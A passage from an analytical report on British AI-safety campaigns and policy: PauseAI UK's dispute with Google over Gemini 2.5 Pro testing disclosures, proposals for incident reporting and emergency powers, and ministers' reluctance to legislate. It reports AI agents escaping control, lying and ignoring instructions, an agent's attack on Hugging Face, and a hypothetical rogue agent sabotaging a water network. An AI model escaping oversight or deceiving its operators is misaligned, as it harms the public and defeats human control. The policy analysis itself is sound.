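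ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in the period Miotti's report covers, but it would like to be much bigger. PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* summarises a post in which Miotti estimated that $50 million a year would significantly improve the chances of an international ban within a few years. With a budget that size, the choice of donors would matter more, because few people can give that much to AI campaigns and several of those who can made their money in technology.

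## PauseAI UK: holding companies to their safety promises

PauseAI UK wants companies to stop developing more powerful frontier models now, whereas ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, which nobody has built. PauseAI UK's best-known appeal to politicians asked for much less. In August 2025, 63 of them signed a letter asking Google DeepMind to be more open about its safety tests. The company then disclosed that it had not given AISI one of its most capable models until after the public release.

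### A halt to frontier development, by treaty

According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the international movement wants a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Companies could still build specialised systems, such as those that help doctors diagnose patients. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said campaigners were "just asking not to develop the next generation of AI" (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On that description, people could keep using the models they already have.

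It is less clear when the halt would end. PauseAI UK wants it to last until there is a "clear consensus" that companies can safely build such systems and governments can safely control them. The movement would leave the decision to an international AI safety agency. Researchers disagree so widely about the risks that a consensus might take decades. Miller would probably see that as a reason to wait, since he told Foot that a 10% chance of human extinction without a pause was "somewhat optimistic".

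PauseAI wants a treaty because a company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that stopped alone would fear losing wealth and power. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, used this argument against a pause in 2026, saying that other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. In PauseAI UK's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, Miller replied that no serious campaigner wanted Britain to stop unilaterally. He wanted Britain, which had hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, to lead the way to an agreement. This addresses Kendall's objection, but it also means that no bill at Westminster could deliver PauseAI UK's main goal.

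PauseAI cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is a close match, because industry found substitutes for CFCs and armies could manage without blinding lasers, whereas governments expect frontier AI to bring them great economic and military advantages. PauseAI has a better argument about enforcement. Very few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so governments would have only a few places to inspect. But these companies are American, Taiwanese and Dutch, so Britain has little direct power over any of them.

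### Volunteers, protests and constituents' letters

PauseAI UK relies on volunteers partly because it has little money. In a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, it named two staff, a director and a deputy, and said it had about three months' funding left. It had raised around £13,000 from individuals in the previous two months, while its staff and activities cost roughly £100,000 a year.

PauseAI UK also expects AI companies to lobby hard against any restriction, and thinks politicians will resist that lobbying only if enough voters push the other way. According to PauseAI's strategy, "every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist" by emailing politicians, meeting them and staying in touch. Constituents start with an advantage over ControlAI's professional briefers, who had to win over offices that had never heard of them. MPs' staff treat constituents' letters as part of the job, and the MP may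 need the writer's vote.

Protests bring in new volunteers and attract journalists. Miller told Foot that only two people came to the first British one, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In February 2026 around 300 marched through King's Cross, though about half came from Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with the harm AI already does. That September, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about extinction. On 21 November about a thousand people marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street (CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) credited PauseAI with the turnout.

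The growth is rapid, but a thousand people is still a small crowd for a national demonstration in London. More people seem to have joined because of alarming news than because of PauseAI UK's own efforts. The group expects this and sees its job as organising people who are already worried.

### What Google promised at Seoul

PauseAI UK's campaign against Google concerned a promise the company made in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government called the agreement a world first. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains eight numbered commitments, all voluntary.

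Under the first commitment, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it. They "should also consider" evaluations by outsiders, such as independent testers or their home governments, "as appropriate". Under the next three, each company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, and decides in advance what to do if it cannot. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The fifth and sixth commitments are to keep improving these methods and to make people inside the company responsible for them.

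The last two commitments concern openness. In the seventh, companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. In the eighth, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

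The text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for publishing test results. It defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google has its headquarters in the United States, so the references to home governments did not oblige it to give AISI anything.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on common tests. Developers usually release a new model with a model card, a document that describes what the model can do and how they tested it. Google did not publish one that day, but according to TIME magazine it offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users within days.

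On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model left the experimental stage. Six days later Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered direct questions about whether AISI, which had tested earlier Gemini models, had tested this one.

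The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME counted eight pages, with only a brief section on safety tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) counted six and quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous, and it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's briefing for politicians, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of these documents named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

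PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for 30 June. It said in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that it expected more than 100 people, and afterwards described the protest as its biggest so far.

### Four written questions and a Lords exchange

By then MPs had started to ask ministers about Google. On 24 June one asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with the company. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was talking to all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark also welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published.

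A more direct question on 2 July asked what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark gave the same answer, without mentioning the model or saying whether the government had made any assessment. A third question asked how ministers would ensure that all the signatories kept their promises. The reply, also in Parallel Parliament, was the same text without the references to Google.

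Clark said more about legislation. Asked whether the government would make testing before deployment compulsory, Clark said on 8 July that it would "bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on its manifesto commitment, according to Parallel Parliament. Clark did not say whether the legislation would require testing.

On 21 July, Viscount Colville of Culross, a peer with no party, asked in the Lords whether the case added to the pressure to put safety testing on a statutory basis (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Vallance replied that safety was very important, described AISI's work with companies and said the government would be "very vigilant" (Westminster Brief). He did not say whether Google had kept its promise or whether its conduct strengthened the argument for a law.

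### The letter of 29 August and Google's reply

PauseAI UK then wrote an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. It gave the letter to TIME before publishing it on 29 August. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and made three requests:

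1. Google should define deployment so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. For each model, it should state which government agencies and independent organisations were testing it, and exactly when.

TIME and Nolan reported 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's page lists 63, presumably because a few signed late. Only 36 of the 63 sat at Westminster, 14 as MPs and 22 in the Lords, including two bishops. The other 27 sat in the devolved legislatures. Three of the MPs were Labour and two were Conservatives, one of them the former science minister George Freeman. All four Green MPs, all four Plaid Cymru MPs and one independent also signed. The peers included Viscount Colville, as well as Lord Browne and Baroness Kidron, who both also support ControlAI's campaign.

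The letter's requests were modest, and its signatories were not asking for a pause, but part of it went further than ControlAI's statement. It cited estimates by leading researchers of a 10% or greater chance that AI could cause human extinction, and continued, "These are not distant hypotheticals but near-term possibilities". Politicians signed the letter in their own names, but their published comments were mostly about trust and openness. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, wrote that "Big Tech shouldn't be above the commitments they make", a view that doesn't depend on any opinion about extinction. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

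Google denied the charge. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", a spokesperson told TIME, adding that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the others. It also answered a question it had avoided in April, telling the magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March, so the British government's testers had played no part in the decision to release it.

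### Whether Google broke its word

The case against Google is weakest on testing. The first commitment was to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. It was to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the judgement to the company. In its briefing, PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

The delay to the model card is not a clear breach of the Seoul text either, because the companies set no deadline. Viscount Colville told the Lords that the companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a safety card, but they did not promise that at Seoul. His description better fits a pledge made at the White House in July 2023, when Google and other companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune thought this pledge almost certainly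 covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK may have preferred the Seoul commitments because Britain had helped to negotiate them, but the American pledge gave it stronger grounds to complain about the missing report.

PauseAI UK had a much better case on the eighth commitment, to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved. Google could have met it by stating in one sentence that no government had tested the model before release. Instead, it did not answer a direct question, then published several documents that left this unclear. Google gave the explanation 157 days after the release, when a magazine was about to print the accusation.

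On the most natural reading, Google broke the eighth commitment between March and August 2025. Google could argue that the commitment sets no deadline, so a late explanation still counts, but that would make the promise almost impossible to break. It could also argue that the commitment requires only a general account of how a company works with outsiders, not one for every model. That is a fair reading of loose wording, but a general account is of little use to someone who wants to know whether AISI has checked a particular model. There is no good evidence that Google broke the first commitment.

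### What Google changed afterwards

Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before releasing it later in 2025. PauseAI UK has pointed out that this came a couple of months after the letter, and the criticism may well have helped. But AISI had tested earlier Gemini models too, so Google could have been returning to its usual practice. The change also falls short of what the signatories requested, and neither TIME nor Nolan reported any promise to redefine deployment or publish a timetable.

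In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models. The minister, Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament. But in June another minister named two models AISI had been given access to, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The public therefore learns about access when a company or minister chooses to mention it, and cannot tell which developers are withholding it.

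Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". At the end of August, xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4, released in July. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That made sense for a British campaign, though it meant companies with worse records attracted less criticism.

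Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three had not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

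The Seoul commitments were still of some use, because they gave PauseAI UK an agreed standard to hold Google to. Without them, Google might never have disclosed when AISI received the model. But it took a protest, questions in both Houses and dozens of signatures to get that one fact. Ministers, who had helped to arrange the commitments, never said publicly whether Google had kept them. They had a reason to be tactful, since AISI tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with their developers, as Narayan put it in an answer in Parallel Parliament.

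### From a complaint about Google to a liability law

Critics can fairly object that the letter complained about one company and did not propose legislation. All three of its requests were to Google, which could have granted them without any change in the law, and other developers would have had no new obligations. Better reports at release also would not have covered models that companies are still testing, such as the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

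PauseAI UK had legislation in mind. Its briefing listed "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation" as one reason for holding Google to account, and Miller told TIME that it was time for "real regulation". Someone drafting a law could reasonably start with the letter's requests, because they identify what the Seoul text left open: when a model counts as deployed, when the developer must report, and what it must disclose about outside tests. A statute would also need to specify who judges compliance and what the penalty is. If it only copied the eighth commitment, a company could state that nobody outside had tested its model and still release it.

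The campaign also gave PauseAI UK access to Parliament. The group says it proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025, where several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. In 2026 it asked MPs and peers for two changes to the law. One was an amendment to the cyber bill that would create a way to report cyberattacks to AISI when the attackers had used AI in new ways. The amendment would help AISI learn more about misuse, but it would not give developers any new duties before release.

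The other is a law making AI companies legally responsible when their models enable critical harms, such as cyberattacks on national infrastructure. On its page for a day of lobbying at Parliament on 23 June 2026, PauseAI UK cited a case from that February in which one person used commercially available AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the data of 195 million people. It argued that companies that profit from creating catastrophic risks should be responsible when the harm occurs.

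Volunteers could use an online tool to email their MP for an appointment. Those who got no reply could fill in a "green card" at Parliament, and staff would send it into the chamber to ask the MP to come out and meet them. The event page listed only 12 people as going. Even so, three constituents from Oxford had 45 minutes with their MP, who later signed the campaign's open letter to the prime minister.

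PauseAI UK considers liability the most useful AI law that Britain could realistically pass soon. Parliament would not have to decide which tests a model must pass, and developers that expected to pay for disasters would have a reason to test their models well. But courts award damages only after harm has occurred. The prospect of a lawsuit might make a company more careful about hackers, but a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore poorly suited to the danger that PauseAI UK exists to prevent. Labour had promised a different law, which would have required developers to submit their models for testing whether or not anyone had been harmed.

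## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its advice on AI law

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has two main proposals for an AI law, which are to require companies to tell the government about serious incidents and to give the government emergency powers to order those companies to act. The Centre takes these proposals mainly to ministers and officials. There is no record that it has ever run a pledge or collected parliamentarians' signatures.

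### Policy advice, placements and Open Philanthropy's money

The Centre's staff advise on policy decisions, look for weaknesses in officials' plans and organise workshops. They also help place specialists in government, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki. The specialists learn how departments make decisions, and the departments get expertise they may lack.

People also move from government to the Centre. The biographies in Ord and Mercer's *Future Proof* (2021), an early Centre report, show that its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been a policy adviser in a secretary of state's office. His co-author Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. ControlAI started by emailing strangers, whereas people with this background know whom to approach and what a workable proposal looks like.

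The Centre is also much better funded than PauseAI UK. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a grant of £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. The grant alone comes to about £1.3 million a year, 13 times what PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost, although it also has to cover the Centre's work on other risks. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so he, like Jaan Tallinn at ControlAI, has had a financial interest in a company that the proposed law would regulate.

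The Centre's contact with Parliament is harder to trace. In January 2026 PauseAI UK (2026) sent the committee examining the cyber bill a long submission with draft amendments, but the Centre has no known submission on the bill. PauseAI UK quoted a paper the Centre had co-written in 2023, so the Centre's research still reached the committee. Private briefings leave even less evidence, because MPs who take the Centre's advice don't appear on a public list the way ControlAI's signatories do.

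### The 2024 proposal for reporting AI incidents

Writing for the Centre and a security research group at the Alan Turing Institute, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) found Britain "inadequately resilient" to the risks from AI. They wanted developers to share information about their models with regulators.

The Centre developed part of this idea into a plan for incident reporting and published it shortly before the July 2024 election. According to Verdict, the Centre hoped the next government would adopt stronger safety rules. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane took as models aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate reports of failures so that one airline or hospital can learn from another's mistakes. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014, but the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of them.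 Some regulators would receive reports about their own sectors, but Shaffer Shane expected those reports to miss new kinds of harm frontier models might cause.

The proposal covered a wide range of harms, not only catastrophes. These included AI wrongly cutting off someone's benefits, criminals using a model to help develop a biological weapon, and chatbots giving dangerous advice to people who trusted them. In one example, a Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after an AI system encouraged him to.

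Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps:

1. Public bodies would report failures in their own AI systems. The government could do this by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use.
2. The department would ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps in reporting were.
3. It would then build a team to investigate incidents and perhaps a trial database, which could eventually take reports from every regulator.

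Ministers could have taken all three steps without an Act of Parliament, because the recording standard is a matter of government policy. That made the plan easy to adopt, but it also meant the first steps put no legal duty on AI companies, so a developer could still have chosen not to report that its model had behaved dangerously in testing.

### Company reports and emergency powers, September 2025

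The Centre asked for much more in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025, during Labour's annual conference. Shaffer Shane, by then its director of AI policy, made 34 proposals that the Centre hoped ministers would include in the promised bill, according to TIME. He based the framework on Britain's approach to biological security, which combines monitoring and trying to prevent threats with preparing for and responding to outbreaks.

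Two of the proposals needed new law. The first would require AI companies to report serious security incidents involving their systems to the government, whether or not anyone in Britain had already noticed the damage.

The second was a set of emergency powers for the government to use during an acute incident. According to Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, officials could demand information from an AI company, direct its actions and, if necessary, restrict access to its models. No existing statute on AI could simply be extended to provide these powers, so the Centre wanted them in the promised bill.

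The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers a general power to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. They must first be satisfied that existing law may be too weak or too slow, and the regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. In theory, ministers could use these regulations to give orders to an AI company. Shaffer Shane objected that officials might need action within hours in a crisis, and that "20- or 50 year-old legislation" written for other emergencies was a poor way to get it. With a dedicated power, the government and the companies could work out beforehand who would give an order, who would receive it and how to carry it out. The Centre wanted leading AI companies to take part in regular exercises for this reason.

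It also wanted the government to publish an AI Security Strategy, which would need no legislation. When a parliamentarian asked whether one was planned, Narayan replied on 5 March 2026 by describing the government's existing work with industry and its allies and pointing to the National Security Strategy, according to Westminster Brief.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

In 2026 the Centre turned to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot easily stop it. The House of Lords Library says experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk. It cites AISI's finding in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving, but nobody knows how fast they will advance or whether models will use them.

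In early February, the Centre published a paper on how the government could govern the risk and a piece introducing the Loss of Control Observatory, a prototype for finding cases in which AI systems in ordinary use had behaved in worrying ways on their own. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of the Centre's AI page, lists both.

The Observatory addresses a weakness in much of the evidence that campaigners use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Researchers usually test for it in artificial situations, as Apollo Research did, so critics can argue that models may never behave that way in real use. Laboratory tests also cannot alert anyone to an incident as it happens. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore looked for real cases in publicly available information.

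The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The incidents included systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control. The rise is worrying but hard to interpret. Models may have become less reliable, but people may also have used more AI agents or paid more attention to incidents after OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face that month. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often people used the agents, and the companies hold most of those figures.

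Public sources also omit incidents that companies keep to themselves. This gap is part of why the Observatory's work strengthens the case for compulsory reporting. AISI funds the Observatory, so the government is paying researchers to search public sources for incidents that it has no general power to make companies report. The funding also gives the Centre a financial tie to AISI, whose future role it advises on.

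### A rogue agent in a water company's network

A made-up case shows what the proposals would change. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. On Monday its engineers discover that the agent has escaped and is using stolen passwords to enter other organisations' computers, including an English water company's. On Wednesday the agent disrupts the pumps, and thousands of homes lose their water.

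Under present law, the developer has no general duty to tell the British government on Monday that its agent has escaped. It might have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours if the incident exposed personal data it was responsible for. It could call AISI voluntarily, and a careful company probably would. But it might prefer to investigate first, especially if its lawyers are worried about admitting fault.

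The water company does have a duty to report under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover large providers of essential services such as water, energy and transport. A provider must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of an incident that has significantly disrupted its service. The company may have nothing to report while the agent is only reading files. When the pumps fail on Wednesday, it has until Saturday to notify the regulator.

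The regulator passes the report to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, which can help the company remove the intruder. But the rules classify an incident by its effects, such as how many people lost their supply and for how long. PauseAI UK pointed out in its evidence that the rules take no account of whether an AI system behaved in a new way, and that no one has to tell AISI. If the agent has also entered a rail operator's network, the two reports might seem to describe separate attacks.

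By now officials may have traced the attack to the developer. They can ask it to shut down the agent and hand over its records. If it refuses, the police can go to court, or ministers can try to use the Civil Contingencies Act. Going to court may be slow when the developer and its computers are abroad.

The cyber bill would improve the water company's part of this. It would require a first report within 24 hours and would also cover incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not. Ministers could give national security directions to the organisations the bill regulates, but making frontier models would not by itself make a developer one of them. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, recorded the bill as being at report stage in the Commons in May 2026.

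Under the Centre's proposals, the developer would tell the government soon after Monday's discovery, before the water company knew that anything was wrong. Officials could demand a list of the networks the agent had entered and warn their owners. They could also order the developer to cut off the agent's computing power, and to restrict access to the model if other people could make it do the same thing. The water company might then change its passwords on Tuesday and keep its pumps running.

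That outcome depends on details a statute would have to settle, including what counts as "serious" and how quickly a company must report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which did not come from the Centre, suggested requiring providers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, explaining why it was safe enough. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the provider would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. This would catch near misses that a vague word like "serious" might not. But a model still in testing might not have a national security case yet, so Parliament would need to make sure the duty also covered an escape from the laboratory.

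Neither version would help if the developer failed to notice the escape, as OpenAI reportedly did for a week. An order to restrict British customers' access would not stop an agent running on computers abroad. To stop it, the government would have to direct the developer itself, which might comply to keep its British business but might also receive conflicting orders from the US government.

The AI-assisted cyberattack that Burnham described in November 2026 illustrates a different problem. When attackers use a company's model, the company may have useful records of what they did without knowing that the model was used in a serious incident. A reporting duty would work in such cases only if companies also looked for misuse.

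### Whether quiet advice asks for enough

The first argument for the Centre's approach is that it supplies the kind of detail shown in that example. A minister who agrees with ControlAI's four-sentence statement still has to decide who reports what, to whom and by when. Public campaigns can persuade politicians that they need a law, but are less suited to settling these questions. Ministers are also more likely to discuss a weakness in their plans with an adviser who won't publicise it. And if a disaster suddenly makes them want to legislate, they will probably use proposals that someone has already worked out.

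Quiet advice is harder for voters to scrutinise, however. They can see who signed ControlAI's statement and ask their MP about it, but they cannot easily find out what the Centre told an official or whether the official listened. Placements also make it harder to distinguish outside advice from the government's own thinking. The Centre's published papers partly help, since anyone can compare them with what ministers later do, but they do not show what happened in between.

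A campaigner for a ban would object more strongly to the Centre's proposals. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". Reports and emergency orders come after something has gone wrong. They might protect the water supply, but if ControlAI is right about superintelligence, the government would have no chance to respond once people had lost control of it.

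The Centre can reply that its framework includes prevention as well as response, and that it also works on regulating frontier AI. Shaffer Shane was describing what Britain could do about mostly American companies at a time when the US government treated regulation of their models as hostile to its economic interests. Preparation is useful even if Parliament later passes stricter rules, because tests can miss dangers. According to The Straits Times, AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Supporters of a ban could cite the same finding as a reason not to build those systems.

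This is a good defence of including emergency powers in an AI law, but a weaker defence of making them the main demand. Although the Centre's proposals were moderate, they were still delayed, because it had designed many of them for a bill that ministers kept postponing. Advisers can improve a law that a government wants to pass, but they have little leverage over a government that has lost interest. Getting such a government to act takes pressure from Parliament or the public, or an event that ministers cannot ignore.

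Ministers moved closer to the Centre's position on 12 October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed its agent's escape. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would consider using the cyber bill and its wider regime to improve how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the NCSC would also plan responses to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The Centre had wanted incident reporting since 2024, but PauseAI UK had also proposed adding it to the cyber bill nine months before the announcement, so it is difficult to say whose advice influenced ministers. The government promised to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The reference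 to operators suggests that organisations such as the water company would have duties, but it leaves open whether the developer would have to report anything.

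## Why the government has not legislated, and the replies

In September 2026 ministers were still saying that they might legislate on frontier AI. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, had written to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before.

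About ten weeks later a more senior minister, the business secretary Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out one of those interventions. He told the BBC on 6 December that a law to slow or regulate frontier AI could cut Britain off from the most advanced models, as Constantin reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026). He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, although compulsory testing was the main feature of the short bill that his own party, Labour, had worked on in its first months in office.

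He and other ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. Some of these reasons are good arguments against a British ban on superintelligence but much weaker arguments against a duty to test.

### Existing regulators and general-purpose models

Reynolds said that Britain relies on each sector's regulator to oversee AI (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). There is a good case for this. A system that reads hospital scans and one that assesses loan applications go wrong in different ways, and the regulators of medicine and finance already understand those businesses and have legal powers over them. A general AI law might duplicate or contradict their rules. It might also go out of date quickly, whereas regulators can revise their guidance whenever the technology changes.

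The arrangement is less effective at regulating the company that builds the underlying model. If a bank uses a frontier model in a chatbot that misleads customers, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against the bank. But no sector regulator is responsible for checking whether the same model is also good at breaking into computer networks before the developer releases it. Narayan conceded in February that most regulators judge compliance only after release.

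Even organisations enthusiastic about AI doubt that the regulators are ready. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that regulators need "significantly increased funding, AI expertise and powers". Ministers can provide the money and the experts without Parliament's help, but new powers usually need an Act. The institute thought that if the government began with a narrow bill on frontier AI, it should build the state's capacity to regulate and its understanding of the risks to public safety.

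The government's record also shows that ministers legislate when they think existing law falls short. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a ban on social media for under-16s. "Wherever new harms emerge, we have acted decisively," he said. Acting after harms emerge is reasonable when people can see the harms and the law can later reduce them, but it is a poor approach to a loss of control over AI, which might be impossible to reverse.

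### Four factory inspectors and a hundred AI experts

Narayan's more original argument was that expertise can protect people better than a statute. During the Industrial Revolution, he said, Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 the state set up a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning that established an important principle, and said protecting people meant "creating the institutions with deep expertise to act".

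In his account, AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, is that kind of institution. The government can assign its staff to work on a new danger without waiting for a bill to pass. Narayan said "we will legislate wherever necessary" but "we won't look to law alone".

The work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) supports much of this. AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. It has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. A legal duty to test would achieve little if nobody in government could judge the quality of the tests. The autumn Budget also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

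But Parliament created the factory inspectors by law. The Factory Act 1833 gave them the right to enter mills, make rules and penalise owners who broke them. Earlier Acts had failed largely because they left enforcement to local magistrates and unpaid visitors, and Parliament responded with a stronger one. AISI has the expertise but cannot enter a company's premises or demand a model. Narayan's example is therefore as good an argument for giving AISI's experts some legal powers as it is against passing a law that nobody can enforce.

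The Conservative government that founded the institute did not present it as an alternative to regulation either. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's research would "provide technical tools for governance and regulation". In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak said, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." ControlAI claims in a briefing for politicians that Labour's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for AI and economic growth, already promised to make AISI a statutory body.

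A better objection ministers could make to giving AISI legal powers is that developers may show more to a partner than to an inspector who can fine them. An engineer who now mentions an odd test result over the phone might have to consult the company's lawyers first. One response is to separate investigation from regulation, as aviation does. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI could likewise go on testing models while another regulator decided whether to block a release. This would not remove the problem, because companies would know that AISI's findings could be used against them, but AISI's staff could continue to work as scientists.

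### Rules for one country and the Manchester Compact

According to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), Reynolds said dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting them to go away. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, and that no country could control them by passing a law on its own. He thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Narayan had made a related point in October, that developers increasingly publish capable models for anyone to download, which makes it "impossible to be an isolated island".

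Burnham's alternative is an international agreement. He set it out on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne, whose committee had reported on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked how the government would deal with AI-enabled attacks and with systems advancing faster than people could make them safe. According to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister answered by reading from a letter he had just received from AISI.

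The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They were very unsure, but believed that if nothing changed, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it.

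As Self reported in *Burnham* (2026), the directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A bill often takes most of a year to become law, so a government that waited for clear evidence could easily act too late. But the directors' uncertainty is also a reason for caution, since Parliament might write detailed rules for a danger that turned out differently. It could reduce that risk by putting the basic duties in an Act and letting ministers update the required tests through regulations.

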